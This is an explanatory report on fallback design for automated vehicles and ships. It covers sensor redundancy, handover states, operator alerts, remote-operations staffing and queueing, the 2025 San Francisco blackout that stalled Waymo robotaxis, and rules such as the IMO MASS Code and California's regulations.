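In fog, the model's scores for measuring another vehicle's speed are 0.90 for radar, 0.33 for lidar and 0.18 for a camera. A simplified car with one forward sensor of each type scores 0.945. If the radar fails, the car scores 0.45, or 48 per cent of normal. That is below the 70 per cent of normal perception the model requires for the car to keep driving after a failure, and also below the 50 per cent it requires for a safe stop.

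Ferreira and Fallahi's full design passed the overall test but failed the directional one in six cases. The worst case was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed. They then kept the hardware the same and changed the car's instructions for five kinds of sensor failure. For each kind, the car could either keep driving or make a controlled stop, which gives 32 combinations. Only four passed, and all four had the car stop whenever it lost all its cameras, all its lidars or all its radars.

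Removing parts was much less productive. The rear camera was the only component the car could do without, and only under two of the four passing combinations. Reorienting sensors or merging two into one gave more options, and the best design reduced lifetime costs by 5.55 per cent. But Ferreira and Fallahi left out the cost of towing, interrupted trips and idle cars, so a policy of stopping looks cheaper in their model than it is. They also made up all the inputs, so we can't draw conclusions about any real car from the results. Their method is useful because designers who follow it must decide what the car should do after a failure before choosing how many sensors to fit.

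*Graceful degradation* means giving up functions in planned steps, so that a failure does not immediately end the whole operation. Aniculaesei and colleagues built a version of this for parcel delivery vehicles. An onboard monitor, which they call a dependability cage, calculates a zone around the vehicle that must stay clear of obstacles and checks other safety requirements during the drive. When the vehicle can no longer meet these requirements, responsibility can pass to a safety operator in a control centre, who intervenes at a level suited to the situation. In one example, a car with its hazard lights on partly blocks a motorway lane. The operator reduces the automated vehicle's speed while it passes, then returns full control to the automation.

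The researchers evaluated the method in a laboratory and on a test track. The method relies on a fast network with little delay, so it cannot be the only protection. A vehicle that loses its link as it approaches the obstruction has to slow down without the operator.

### Should a person be part of an urgent fallback?

Robotaxi developers aim to leave people out of urgent fallback, while ship designers mostly expect to share control between people and automation. Rødseth and colleagues attribute this difference to the cost of staff, to speed and room to manoeuvre, and to the unpredictability of other people, but these reasons are not equally strong.

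Staffing one control-room seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five full-time people. The owner of a large ship saves money if those five replace most of a crew of 20, but five people supervising one taxi cost as much as the drivers they replace. A robotaxi company therefore needs each operator to cover many cars, so the operator will usually be looking at another car when one suddenly needs help.

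The unpredictability of other people distinguishes ships from cars less clearly, because cars have the same trouble with pedestrians and merging traffic. Aniculaesei and colleagues cite an analysis by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated vehicles had 5.25 times the accident rate of human drivers at dawn and dusk, although they did better in rain. That is a serious weakness, but a remote operator who sees the same dim picture two seconds before impact can't correct it. A robotaxi can at least slow down when its software's confidence is low, whereas a ship that slows too much loses much of its steering because too little water flows over its rudder.

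The time available to respond is a better guide to who should handle a failure than the type of vehicle. The hypothetical ferry with 12 seconds to avoid a kayak has to respond by itself, like a car, while a robotaxi parked in front of a flooded street can wait for a person, like a ship in open water. Robotaxi developers are right to have the vehicle handle emergencies at road speed, and ship designers are right to leave problems that develop over many minutes to a person.

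Since 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, with a technical supervisor who can stop the vehicle or authorise particular manoeuvres. The supervisor can do both remotely, and neither task has to involve steering the vehicle out of an emergency.

Level 3 cars, which remain rare, fall between the two positions because they drive themselves but hand control back to someone in the car. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the example that Aniculaesei and colleagues give, began as a system for slow motorway traffic. The company later obtained German approval for speeds of up to 95 km/h, but left the feature out of the updated S-Class that it presented in January 2026. Part of the difficulty is that UN Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to build an automatic fallback anyway, and to monitor the driver as well. When the driver does respond, the main benefit is often that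 the car avoids an inconvenient stop.

### Singapore's driverless trains

Singapore's North East Line opened in 2003 without drivers. Its operator, SBS Transit, later put staff on every other train and at peak hours, and then on every train throughout the day, according to a Straits Times report that TheEdge reposted in *Driverless trains so good drivers re-introduced on line in Singapore*. SBS Transit added staff because stopped trains were hard to get moving again. The trains had not become dangerous, and they could already stop safely by themselves.

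*Manpower still needed for effective MRT operations*, a letter from Singapore's Land Transport Authority (Chua, 2020), explains that MRT staff fix faults on the spot and can drive a train to a platform so that passengers can get off. More of them work at peak times, when one stalled train delays many others. They also look out for security threats and help passengers, and none of these tasks has to be done within a few seconds.

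Putting a person on board doesn't help much if the system won't let them act. After 15 disruptions between July and September 2025, the government set up a Rail Reliability Taskforce (2025) to examine the network. The taskforce found that a train applies its emergency brakes when it detects a fault in its own signalling equipment, and staff have to check the system and clear any faults before the train can move automatically again. It recommended studying a bypass, already used in Hong Kong, Taipei and Guangzhou, that would let staff drive slowly to the next station while the checks continue. According to Global Railway Review, LTA will assess whether this is feasible.

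The bypass removes an automatic protection, so the train has to run slowly enough for the driver to stop within the distance they can see. With a two-second reaction and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a train at 15 km/h stops in about 17 metres, which a driver can see in a tunnel with headlights. At 80 km/h it needs about 290 metres.

The taskforce also recommended more redundancy. The North East Line draws power from two intakes, and if one fails, the line may have to run fewer or slower trains, which is a degraded state in the sense used here. A larger intake at the depot could power the whole line alone. During a power cut, some newer trains on other lines can use batteries to reach the nearest station without waiting for anyone, and a station is a much better place to stop than wherever the power failed. The taskforce wants batteries on all future trains.

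CNA's *MRT reliability hits another record high in September* (2026) reported that the network averaged 3.38 million train-kilometres between failures that month. The figure covers the whole network, including trains that have always had drivers, and LTA has been changing equipment and maintenance at the same time. To judge what onboard staff contribute, LTA would have to compare how long it takes to clear stalled trains with and without staff on board.

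## Designing the alert and the handover

The vehicle has to be under control throughout a handover, so the automation has to keep steering after it alerts the operator, until the operator has taken over or the vehicle has reached a fallback state.

### The handover as a sequence of states

Rødseth and colleagues describe a ship's controller with four states. In *idle*, which refers only to the software, the operator ashore has control and may be extremely busy. In *automatic navigation*, the controller steers, and it issues a takeover request if the traffic becomes too dense. In *transfer control*, it continues to steer while it waits for the operator. If the response deadline (T_DL) expires before the operator responds, the controller enters its fallback state, the *minimum risk condition*.

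The designer has to work out most of the conditions for moving between these states. A reasonable set would be:

| From | To | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Automatic navigation | The ship is where the automation may navigate, the required sensors work, and the operator has deliberately handed over control |
| Automatic navigation | Transfer control | The automation will soon need help, and T_DL is still longer than the operator's maximum response time (T_MR) |
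| Automatic navigation | Minimum risk condition | The automation needs help, but T_DL is too short for the operator |
| Transfer control | Idle | The operator is at the controls, understands the situation and has accepted control, and the ship has confirmed this over a working link |
| Transfer control | Automatic navigation | The problem has been gone for a set period, and the display shows that the request is over |
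| Transfer control | Minimum risk condition | T_DL has expired, or the operator has ordered the fallback |
| Minimum risk condition | Idle | The operator has accepted control, with the same checks as before |

Suppose T_DL is seven minutes. The operator silences the alarm after 20 seconds, studies the radar and accepts control after two and a half minutes. If the link drops at two minutes, the acceptance never reaches the ship, so the controller keeps steering and starts the fallback at seven minutes.

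Silencing the alarm and accepting control need to be separate actions, because people often silence a noise before they read the message. If one button did both, the ship could stop steering itself while the operator was still finding out what was wrong. When there are minutes to spare, the system could also prompt the operator to select the vessel or obstacle that triggered the handover request. This would take a few seconds and provide some evidence that the operator had found it.

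### What to tell the operator

When a sensor fails, the operator needs to know what the vehicle can no longer do, what still works, what the vehicle is doing, how much time is left and which actions are open. Suppose the hypothetical ferry loses its front lidar in fog. It has slowed to one knot by itself, and a busy kayak route lies about 80 metres ahead. A poor alert would be:

> LIDAR 1 FAULT (E-417). CHECK SENSOR.

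The operator is ashore and can't check the sensor. The alert names a part but gives no hint that the ferry might hit someone. A better one would be:

> FERRY 2 MAY MISS KAYAKS: front lidar lost in fog
> Working: radar, cameras to 40 m, positioning, thrusters
> Now: moving at 1 knot
> Time left: 2 min 30 s, then ferry stops and holds position
> Choose: stop now / return to quay at 1 knot / call guide boat

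The alert describes the danger first, then the broken part, and also states what will happen if nobody answers. It does not offer a return to normal speed, because none of the sensors still working can reliably detect a kayak far enough ahead.

The near-grounding of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* off Norway shows what can happen when an alarm doesn't tell the crew what a fault could lead to. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the ship, with 1,373 people on board, registered 18 low-level alarms for lubricating oil. Each cleared within seconds of the crew acknowledging it. That afternoon, in a storm near the coast, the automation began shutting down generators to protect them, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion. It came within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe,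 2023), written before the final accident report came out, suggests that the engine crew probably did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. Porathe would have given them a button to defer it.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) provides a little evidence on how much text an operator can use. It describes five runs in which remote operators supervised a small autonomous vessel near a flag warning of divers. The researchers raised each alert by hand. An AI model then chose a path and explained it, and the operator took over with a joystick and brought the vessel to the dock. The operators wanted short phrases, a permanent display of who was in control, and hazards marked in the camera view so that they didn't have to keep looking at a map. They also wanted to know when the system had last seen the hazard. These preferences suggest design ideas, but five runs of one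 scenario can't show that those ideas make handovers safer.

The model took about 30 seconds to respond. In that time, a vessel travels about 15 metres at one knot and 150 metres at ten knots. An alert should therefore appear immediately, with any explanation following.

Operators also need to be able to reject the automation's proposal. In a separate test on 40 harbour scenes, the best version of the path selector chose an option that human judges found acceptable 68 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for staying put. An operator who accepted every proposal would therefore have accepted an unsuitable one in about a third of the scenes. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) distinguishes three cases: the operator approves the system's proposal, rejects it and acts manually, or acts manually because there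 is no proposal. In the third case, the alert should show clearly that there is no proposal, or the operator may waste time waiting for one.

### Staged warnings, sound and vibration

Early warnings give people time to prepare, but can make a situation seem less urgent than it is. According to *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers*, researchers had recommended up to 60 seconds' notice for planned takeovers, but that much notice could impair drivers' judgement of urgency and lead to risky behaviour. A staged warning is meant to solve this by becoming more insistent as the deadline approaches.

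*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested a three-stage takeover request in a driving simulator with 32 people who had to take over before a motorway exit. The request gave information, then a warning, then a command. Compared with a single request, it led drivers to look at the road and take over sooner, with less mental workload and more trust. The benefit was greatest for women and for drivers who waited for the final command before responding.

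These results apply best to foreseeable events, such as a ship approaching forecast fog. A lidar that fails without warning leaves no time for an information stage, so the designer needs a version of the alert that starts with the command.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study of drivers who had been allowed to sleep, gives a worked example of escalation:

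1. The reclined seat returns upright. A red steering-wheel symbol appears with the words "Please take over!", and a voice announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds.
2. A tone sounds every 5 seconds.
3. After 25 seconds, the tone becomes continuous.
4. After 30 seconds, an alarm sounds and the car comes to a standstill.

The driver learns what to do and by when, but not why. If a sensor fails, the voice message would also need to include what the car can no longer detect.

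Staging alerts may also reduce the harm from false alarms, which are common when failures are rare. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator experiment by Lee and colleagues in which drivers trusted graded alerts more than all-or-nothing alerts and made fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings. The drivers were distracted and the hazard was always a braking car ahead, so the result may not apply to a control room.

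Someone who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a visual alert. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) combined 19 studies and found that drivers generally responded faster to vibration than to visual alerts, particularly when they were busy with a visual task. Adding other signals to the vibration could improve performance further. Drivers often responded faster to vibration in the hands than in the seat, though this depended on the circumstances. A remote operator who has left the desk won't feel a vibrating seat, so a control room that relied on vibration would need a wearable device.

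Display position also matters. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues ran two user studies with drivers who were typing or searching on a screen (*Your Interface, Your Control*, 2025). For non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings, they recommend longer notice and a head-up display, which puts information in the driver's view of the road. For hazardous events in simple surroundings, they suggest shorter notice and a display lower down. Designers should be careful with the second recommendation, because there is no good reason to delay the alert if a sensor fails 20 seconds before a hazard.

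A person may notice an alert some time after the software sends it. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the smell of peppermint. In a pilot test, people noticed the smell about three seconds after an experimenter operated the spray. In the main study, participants reported smelling it in 8 of 13 trials when the experimenter's cue to spray coincided with the audible request, but in only 2 of 8 when the cue came three seconds earlier. Technical problems reduced the planned 54 trials to 33, too few to rank the designs. The difference between sending and noticing still matters for ordinary alerts, because network delay or a slow display can hold them up.

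### Showing the automation's confidence

A system can display its confidence level continuously instead of waiting for a failure to alert the driver. Kunze, Marshall and Filtness tested such a display, a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it, in a driving simulator. Drivers monitored the situation more often and took over control better, but the display also drew too much of their attention.

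A confidence display helps only if it is accurate. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, a simulator study with 20 people, drivers made more correct takeover decisions when the displayed confidence matched the system's real reliability. If a sensor fails silently and the display stays at 98 per cent, it could easily be worse than showing no number. Accuracy is hard to achieve in such a failure unless the calculation also uses something outside the affected sensor, such as a fog forecast.

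### Porathe's display and the copy ashore

Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display for an operator who has been attending to other ships. It opens automatically with an alarm and shows the situation at a glance, how the ship's software interprets it, and what the software plans to do. It also gives the operator simple ways to intervene, and a timer counts down to when the software will carry out its plan. The display is for decisions over the next one to ten minutes, and Porathe leaves split-second decisions to the automation.

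The 2023 version includes a sketch of a possible collision. An orange border indicates a warning that needs no manual action. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge, and pie charts count down to an automatic turn. The operator also sees the weather, a short analysis and alternative manoeuvres to click on.

The ship always has a plan, even if the operator answers late or the link is lost. It may already be carrying out that plan when the operator arrives, but the operator can overrule it. On Air France flight 447, by contrast, the autopilot simply disconnected.

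Porathe acknowledges that the software has to diagnose the problem correctly before it can choose what to display. If it detects no problem, the display never opens, and if it picks the wrong one, the operator gets clear but wrong information. Asplund and Ulfvengren warn that an interface much simpler than the ship can leave the operator struggling with both the interface and the ship in an emergency. A sensible compromise is to open with the short display but keep the full sensor data one click away.

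For short communication failures, Porathe also proposes that the control centre run an exact copy of the ship's decision software on the same data. When the link drops, the copy would continue from the last known situation and show the operator what the ship is probably doing. It might also receive other vessels' positions through coastal radio.

The copy can predict the ship's decisions much better than other people's. If a boat travelling at 12 knots turns sharply through 90 degrees just after the link drops, it could be about 500 metres from its displayed position a minute later. There was a similar risk on the *Royal Majesty*, where estimated positions looked like satellite fixes. The screen therefore needs to mark simulated objects clearly and show how old the last real data are.

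Porathe tested neither proposal with users in these papers. Pandemic restrictions limited the 2021 paper to desk research, without interviews or focus groups, and the 2023 paper is also a concept paper. The ideas are plausible enough to prototype, but nobody has measured how much response time they would save.

### The rules in the MASS Code

Under Chapter 13 of IMO's MASS Code, each alert should let the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do, and each situation should trigger only one alert where practicable. Only the station of the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence or acknowledge an alert. This prevents a colleague from silencing one that the responsible operator hasn't seen. Other stations may display the alert, and the master should receive alerts at all times.

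The Code's examples include alerts for lost redundancy, for a critical system about to exceed its operational design domain (ODD), for a ship that needs to enter a fallback state, and for a ship that can't. These could be stages of one warning. If a ship lost one of its two radars, the operator would first learn that the ship has no spare, then that it is nearing a channel it can't enter on one radar, and finally that it is about to stop. To follow the rule of one alert per situation, the system should update the original alert at each stage.

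Section 10.7 adds that operators should be able to check the system's output and performance at any time, and should receive feedback on their actions where necessary. An operator who accepts control therefore needs to see that the ship has registered the acceptance.

Under section 18.2.5, only one location can have control at a time, the ship and the control centre should both show which one it is, and the ship must never be without control during a transfer. One way to meet these requirements is to let the ship itself keep the record of who has control:

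1. The new station requests control.
2. The ship sends it the current course, speed, rudder angle, engine settings and open alerts.
3. The operator matches the controls to those settings and accepts.
4. The ship switches to the new station and rejects further commands from the old one.
5. Both stations and the ship display the change.

If the link fails before step 4, the old station keeps control. But under the Code, transfers should also work when a control centre has failed, so the ship needs a rule for ending a station's control after it has been silent for a set time.

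Section 16.5 calls for an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the systems it controls. It should work from any location where someone can control navigation. Unlike a handover that the automation requests, an override can't wait while the system checks that the operator is ready. It also has to remove control from every other location in the same action to comply with the rule in section 18.2.5.

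An independent override is difficult to provide from shore. An on-screen button is a poor override if the faulty navigation computer has to process the command. A separate radio link to a simple switch that disconnects that computer would be better, though it would still depend on the radio signal getting through.

### How handovers go wrong

A single fault can start an alarm flood. Losing the ferry's lidar could trigger separate alerts for the sensor, object detection, reduced speed, lost redundancy and the approaching limit of the ODD. At ten seconds each, reading them would take 50 of the operator's 150 seconds. Grouping the alerts under one cause avoids this delay but can hide a second failure. If a camera fails a minute later, "object detection degraded" is already on the list, so the system has to draw the operator's attention to the new failure.

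Confusion over who has control often looks like an equipment fault. The operator moves the joystick and nothing happens, because the handover still needs a formal acceptance. The opposite mistake, thinking the automation is steering when it isn't, is more dangerous because the operator may do nothing. The operators in *Foundation models on the bridge* had good reason to want a permanent indication of who or what is in control.

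A handover during a manoeuvre can undo what the automation was doing. Porathe suggests a joystick with a button on top that suspends automatic operation. If the operator presses the button halfway through a turn with the stick centred, the ship may straighten up. A ship that should be turning at 30 degrees a minute but holds a straight course for 20 seconds ends up 10 degrees short. After one nautical mile, it is about 320 metres off its intended path. The controller should either finish the turn before it hands over or keep the same rate of turn until the operator deliberately changes it.

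A sensor failure is hardest to notice when the display relies on the failed sensor. The operator receives an alert about a possible obstacle, checks the screen and sees open water, because the screen uses the failed lidar. Under the fire chapter of the IMO code, the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. Designers could apply the same rule to sensor failures. On the ferry, the display could shade the area that the lidar no longer covers and offer the view from a camera on the quay.

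## Staffing a remote operations centre

Even a clear alert goes unanswered while every operator is busy with another vehicle. Companies save money by sharing each operator among many vehicles, so the wait for help depends partly on how many other vehicles need it at the same time.

### Supervision, assistance and driving

A remote supervisor watches the status of one or more vehicles and can order a stop. This work differs from remote assistance and remote driving in the link it needs, the attention it takes and the sensor failures it can deal with:

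| | Supervision | Assistance | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | Small but steady; a delay of seconds is usually tolerable | Pictures or video for a short time; a delay of a second or so is usually tolerable | Continuous video, with a delay of a fraction of a second |
| Attention | Spread over several vehicles for hours | All on one vehicle for seconds or minutes, with no time to warm up | All on one vehicle for the whole drive |
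| Can handle | Faults that the vehicle reports | Uncertain readings, such as an object that could be a rock or a bag | Loss of lidar or radar, if the cameras still give a clear view |
| Can't handle | Silent failures that look normal on the status screen | Failures that also spoil the operator's picture | Loss of the cameras or the link |

If one compressed camera view takes 4 megabits per second, a remote driver with four views needs 16 megabits per second throughout the drive. By comparison, 50 vehicles that each send a 5-kilobit status report every second need only 0.25 megabits per second in total. Delay matters most to the remote driver. If the picture takes 300 milliseconds to arrive and the command takes 80 to return, a car at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time.

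A remote operator may depend on the same camera as the software. If low sun blinds the front camera, both get the same white picture. Operators can help with a failed sensor only if they have another source of information or can interpret a poor picture better than the software does.

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) compares remote assistance with remote driving for a level 4 lorry that runs mainly on motorways between depots. Remote driving suited roadworks and crash sites better, because a remote driver can take over for as long as the road layout stays confusing. Assistance was better where mobile coverage is patchy, because a stopped lorry can wait for the signal to return. When another road user does something unexpected, there is usually no time for either, so the lorry has to respond without remote help.

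The result for bad weather was mixed. A person may make sense of a snow-covered traffic light that the software cannot interpret, but Hans and Walter acknowledge that both kinds of operator often rely on the vehicle's own sensors or cameras. They see assistants as more useful for planning, such as rerouting the lorry before a storm.

They mainly recommend listing the situations the automation can't handle and then choosing the remote system that covers them, which is sensible. Many developers apparently choose remote assistance because it is easier to build. But the comparison is based on reasoning about a single use case, not an experiment, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving.

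### If the link drops

An automated car reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD), so a remote operator guides it through. The link fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car and the automation isn't built for roadworks, so nothing in the system can reliably bring the car to a safe stop.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, propose a rule to close this gap. A company could use remote driving or remote assistance only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without the connection. The company would then no longer need to prove that the connection is reliable enough for safety, which it could hardly do anyway because it doesn't control the mobile network.

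A vehicle that loses its link to the remote driver has to do more than brake in a straight line. In earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, a following car was likely to hit a vehicle that braked this way on an urban road. The dedicated system therefore has to perceive its surroundings. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to detect the lost link and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels 31 metres. If a remote driver took over because the front lidar had failed, another sensor has to detect whether those 31 metres are clear.

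A drawback of the rule is that remote operators could no longer take a vehicle anywhere its automation can't go. The dedicated system also has to work in the roadworks that the main automation couldn't handle, although it only has to stop the vehicle there. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example and have not tested a working system. Still, the rule is persuasive, partly because Hans is a co-author and the rule would restrict what Vay can sell.

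### The staffing sum

Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles sends one help request every two hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. The centre then receives 500 requests an hour. Twelve operators can handle 720 an hour, so they are busy 69 per cent of the time.

The spare 31 per cent is useful because requests arrive at random. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that the length of requests also varies randomly, gives these results:

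| Operators | Requests they can answer in an hour | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 720 | 18% | 16 seconds |
| 9 | 540 | 76% | 90 seconds |

Nine operators look like enough for 500 requests, but most vehicles would have to wait for them.

Now suppose a city-wide event causes each vehicle to request help every ten minutes. Requests rise to 6,000 an hour, or 100 a minute. The operators can answer only 12 a minute, so the queue initially grows by 88 a minute. The growth slows as more vehicles stop, because a waiting vehicle doesn't send another request, but after ten minutes more than half the fleet is waiting. The queue eventually levels off with about 120 vehicles driving, 12 getting help and 868 waiting. Each vehicle that requests help then waits about 72 minutes.

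A much smaller event can use up the spare capacity. If 40 of the 1,000 vehicles each send a request every ten minutes and the rest send requests at the normal rate, the centre receives 720 requests an hour.

Staffing for the worst day would take at least 100 operators, who would be busy only 8 per cent of the time on a normal day. Few companies would pay for that, and people with so little to do would struggle to stay alert. The designer therefore has to limit how many requests one event can cause.

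Staffing plans and sensor voting both assume that failures are independent, so common-cause failures undermine both. Low sun, a satellite jammer or a faulty software update can make hundreds of vehicles request help at the same time. When vehicles share an operator, the maximum response time (T_MR) has to include the wait in the queue. A longer queue can therefore make a previously safe handover unsafe, even if the operator is just as quick. Vehicles also need to wait where they can safely stay for an hour or more, which rules out the middle of a junction.

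### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the reply.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early on, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time they produced a backlog. In its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave the sequence:

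- **12 p.m.:** The first signals go dark, and for several hours the cars have no notable trouble.
- **3 p.m.:** Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power.
- **5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers take longer.
- **5.55 p.m.:** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the queue. The total is a count of stops, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives it as more than 1,500 robotaxis.

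*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It reports that a stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

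Most of the reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending it stopped new trips but didn't clear the cars already in the road.

Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent most of the 2 hours 36 minutes of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The calls would have taken up about half of one person's time over the five hours, so two or three people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly. Adding those staff would cost less than most other improvements to a control room.

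The two accounts differ on how many cars first responders had to move. Waymo knew of two, while SFMTA counted at least four and thought the true number was probably higher because crews had more urgent work than writing reports. SFMTA acknowledges that city records can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly right, although making the cars wait for confirmation was a design decision. The cars had a reasonable way to cross a dark junction on their own, but waiting for confirmation left some of them stuck there.

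Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. But a larger disaster could both increase the demand for help and cut the connection needed to provide it.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. In the hypothetical fleet, requests jump from about 8 a minute to 100, so software could detect the surge almost at once. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests when crossing dark junctions.

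This second change matters more because it reduces demand. The hypothetical fleet would need to cut its requests by about 92 per cent to return to a normal load, and no realistic amount of hiring could do the same. But the change covers only dark traffic lights. After an earthquake, the cars would also request help with rubble, crowds and closed bridges.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, a Waymo manager told supervisors that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many staff it had added. KQED reported that he would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. Waymo said its own roadside teams or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo and the city agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled vehicles.

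Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival could spend a minute on a car that can't move until the one ahead does. A better queue would prioritise the car whose release frees the most others, or one that is blocking an ambulance.

### What companies told the US Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote workers. Aurora (2026) replied that its driverless lorries don't accept remote steering or braking. If nobody answers a request, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. The table combines details from the companies' replies with the delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). These delays are one-way averages unless marked otherwise.

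| Company | Where the remote staff work | Delay | Shifts or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | About 60 days of training |
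| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Length not given |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | Certification for each type of request |

The seventh company, Zoox, gave a worst-case delay of 333 milliseconds.

Only Waymo gave enough information to estimate vehicles per worker. It had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, an average of roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants work as a shared pool, so none watches 43 particular cars. Waymo said in its reply that an exchange usually lasts seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. That weakens Hans and Walter's view that assistance works only once a vehicle has stopped.

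Tesla's approach differs most from the others because its operators can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph, starting from a standstill. Waymo has a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, the figure a regulator would most need to calculate staffing levels. This frequency changes as the technology improves. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, but these shares don't show how far the total number of interactions has fallen.

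Markey's report criticises Waymo's use of overseas staff, who make up about half of its assistants, hold local driving licences instead of American ones and work with a longer delay. The licences are a fair concern, because an assistant may have to interpret American road rules. The delay seems much less important, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when the car keeps control while it waits several seconds for an answer. The queue in San Francisco caused far more delay.

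The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation that casts doubt on this. The remote assistant and the software were meant to check each other, but both failed when an assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

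Some of the best evidence on supervising several vehicles comes from military simulations. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, had 36 licensed pilots fly missions with one simulated drone and with two. The pilots navigated, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. Some had no aid, some had audible alerts and some had an autopilot. Both aids improved overall performance and reduced workload, and the autopilot also improved pilots' ability to search for targets.

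In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to urgent targets. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people perform much worse once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

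By that measure, the hypothetical centre with 12 operators is at its limit on an ordinary day. Fourteen operators would be busy 60 per cent of the time, leaving some spare capacity for a difficult hour.

The number of vehicles one operator can serve depends on how often each needs attention, so the missile study does not establish a limit of 12 vehicles per person. One operator can serve 120 vehicles that each need a minute of attention every two hours, but only 10 that each need a minute every ten minutes. The 70 per cent threshold reduces those numbers to 84 and 7. Both experiments kept the participants busy, so the results may not apply to long, quiet watches.

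### Rules on land and at sea

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Its testing rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, and The Robot Report notes that the new rules also set licensing and training requirements for both. For driverless testing, a company has to:

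- monitor the link continuously, with a redundant network, and describe what the vehicle does if the link fails;
- report average and maximum delays in its safety case, with evidence that its operations can tolerate them;
- since 1 July 2026, for vehicles under 10,001 pounds, certify that staff answer an emergency line within 30 seconds;
- direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official.

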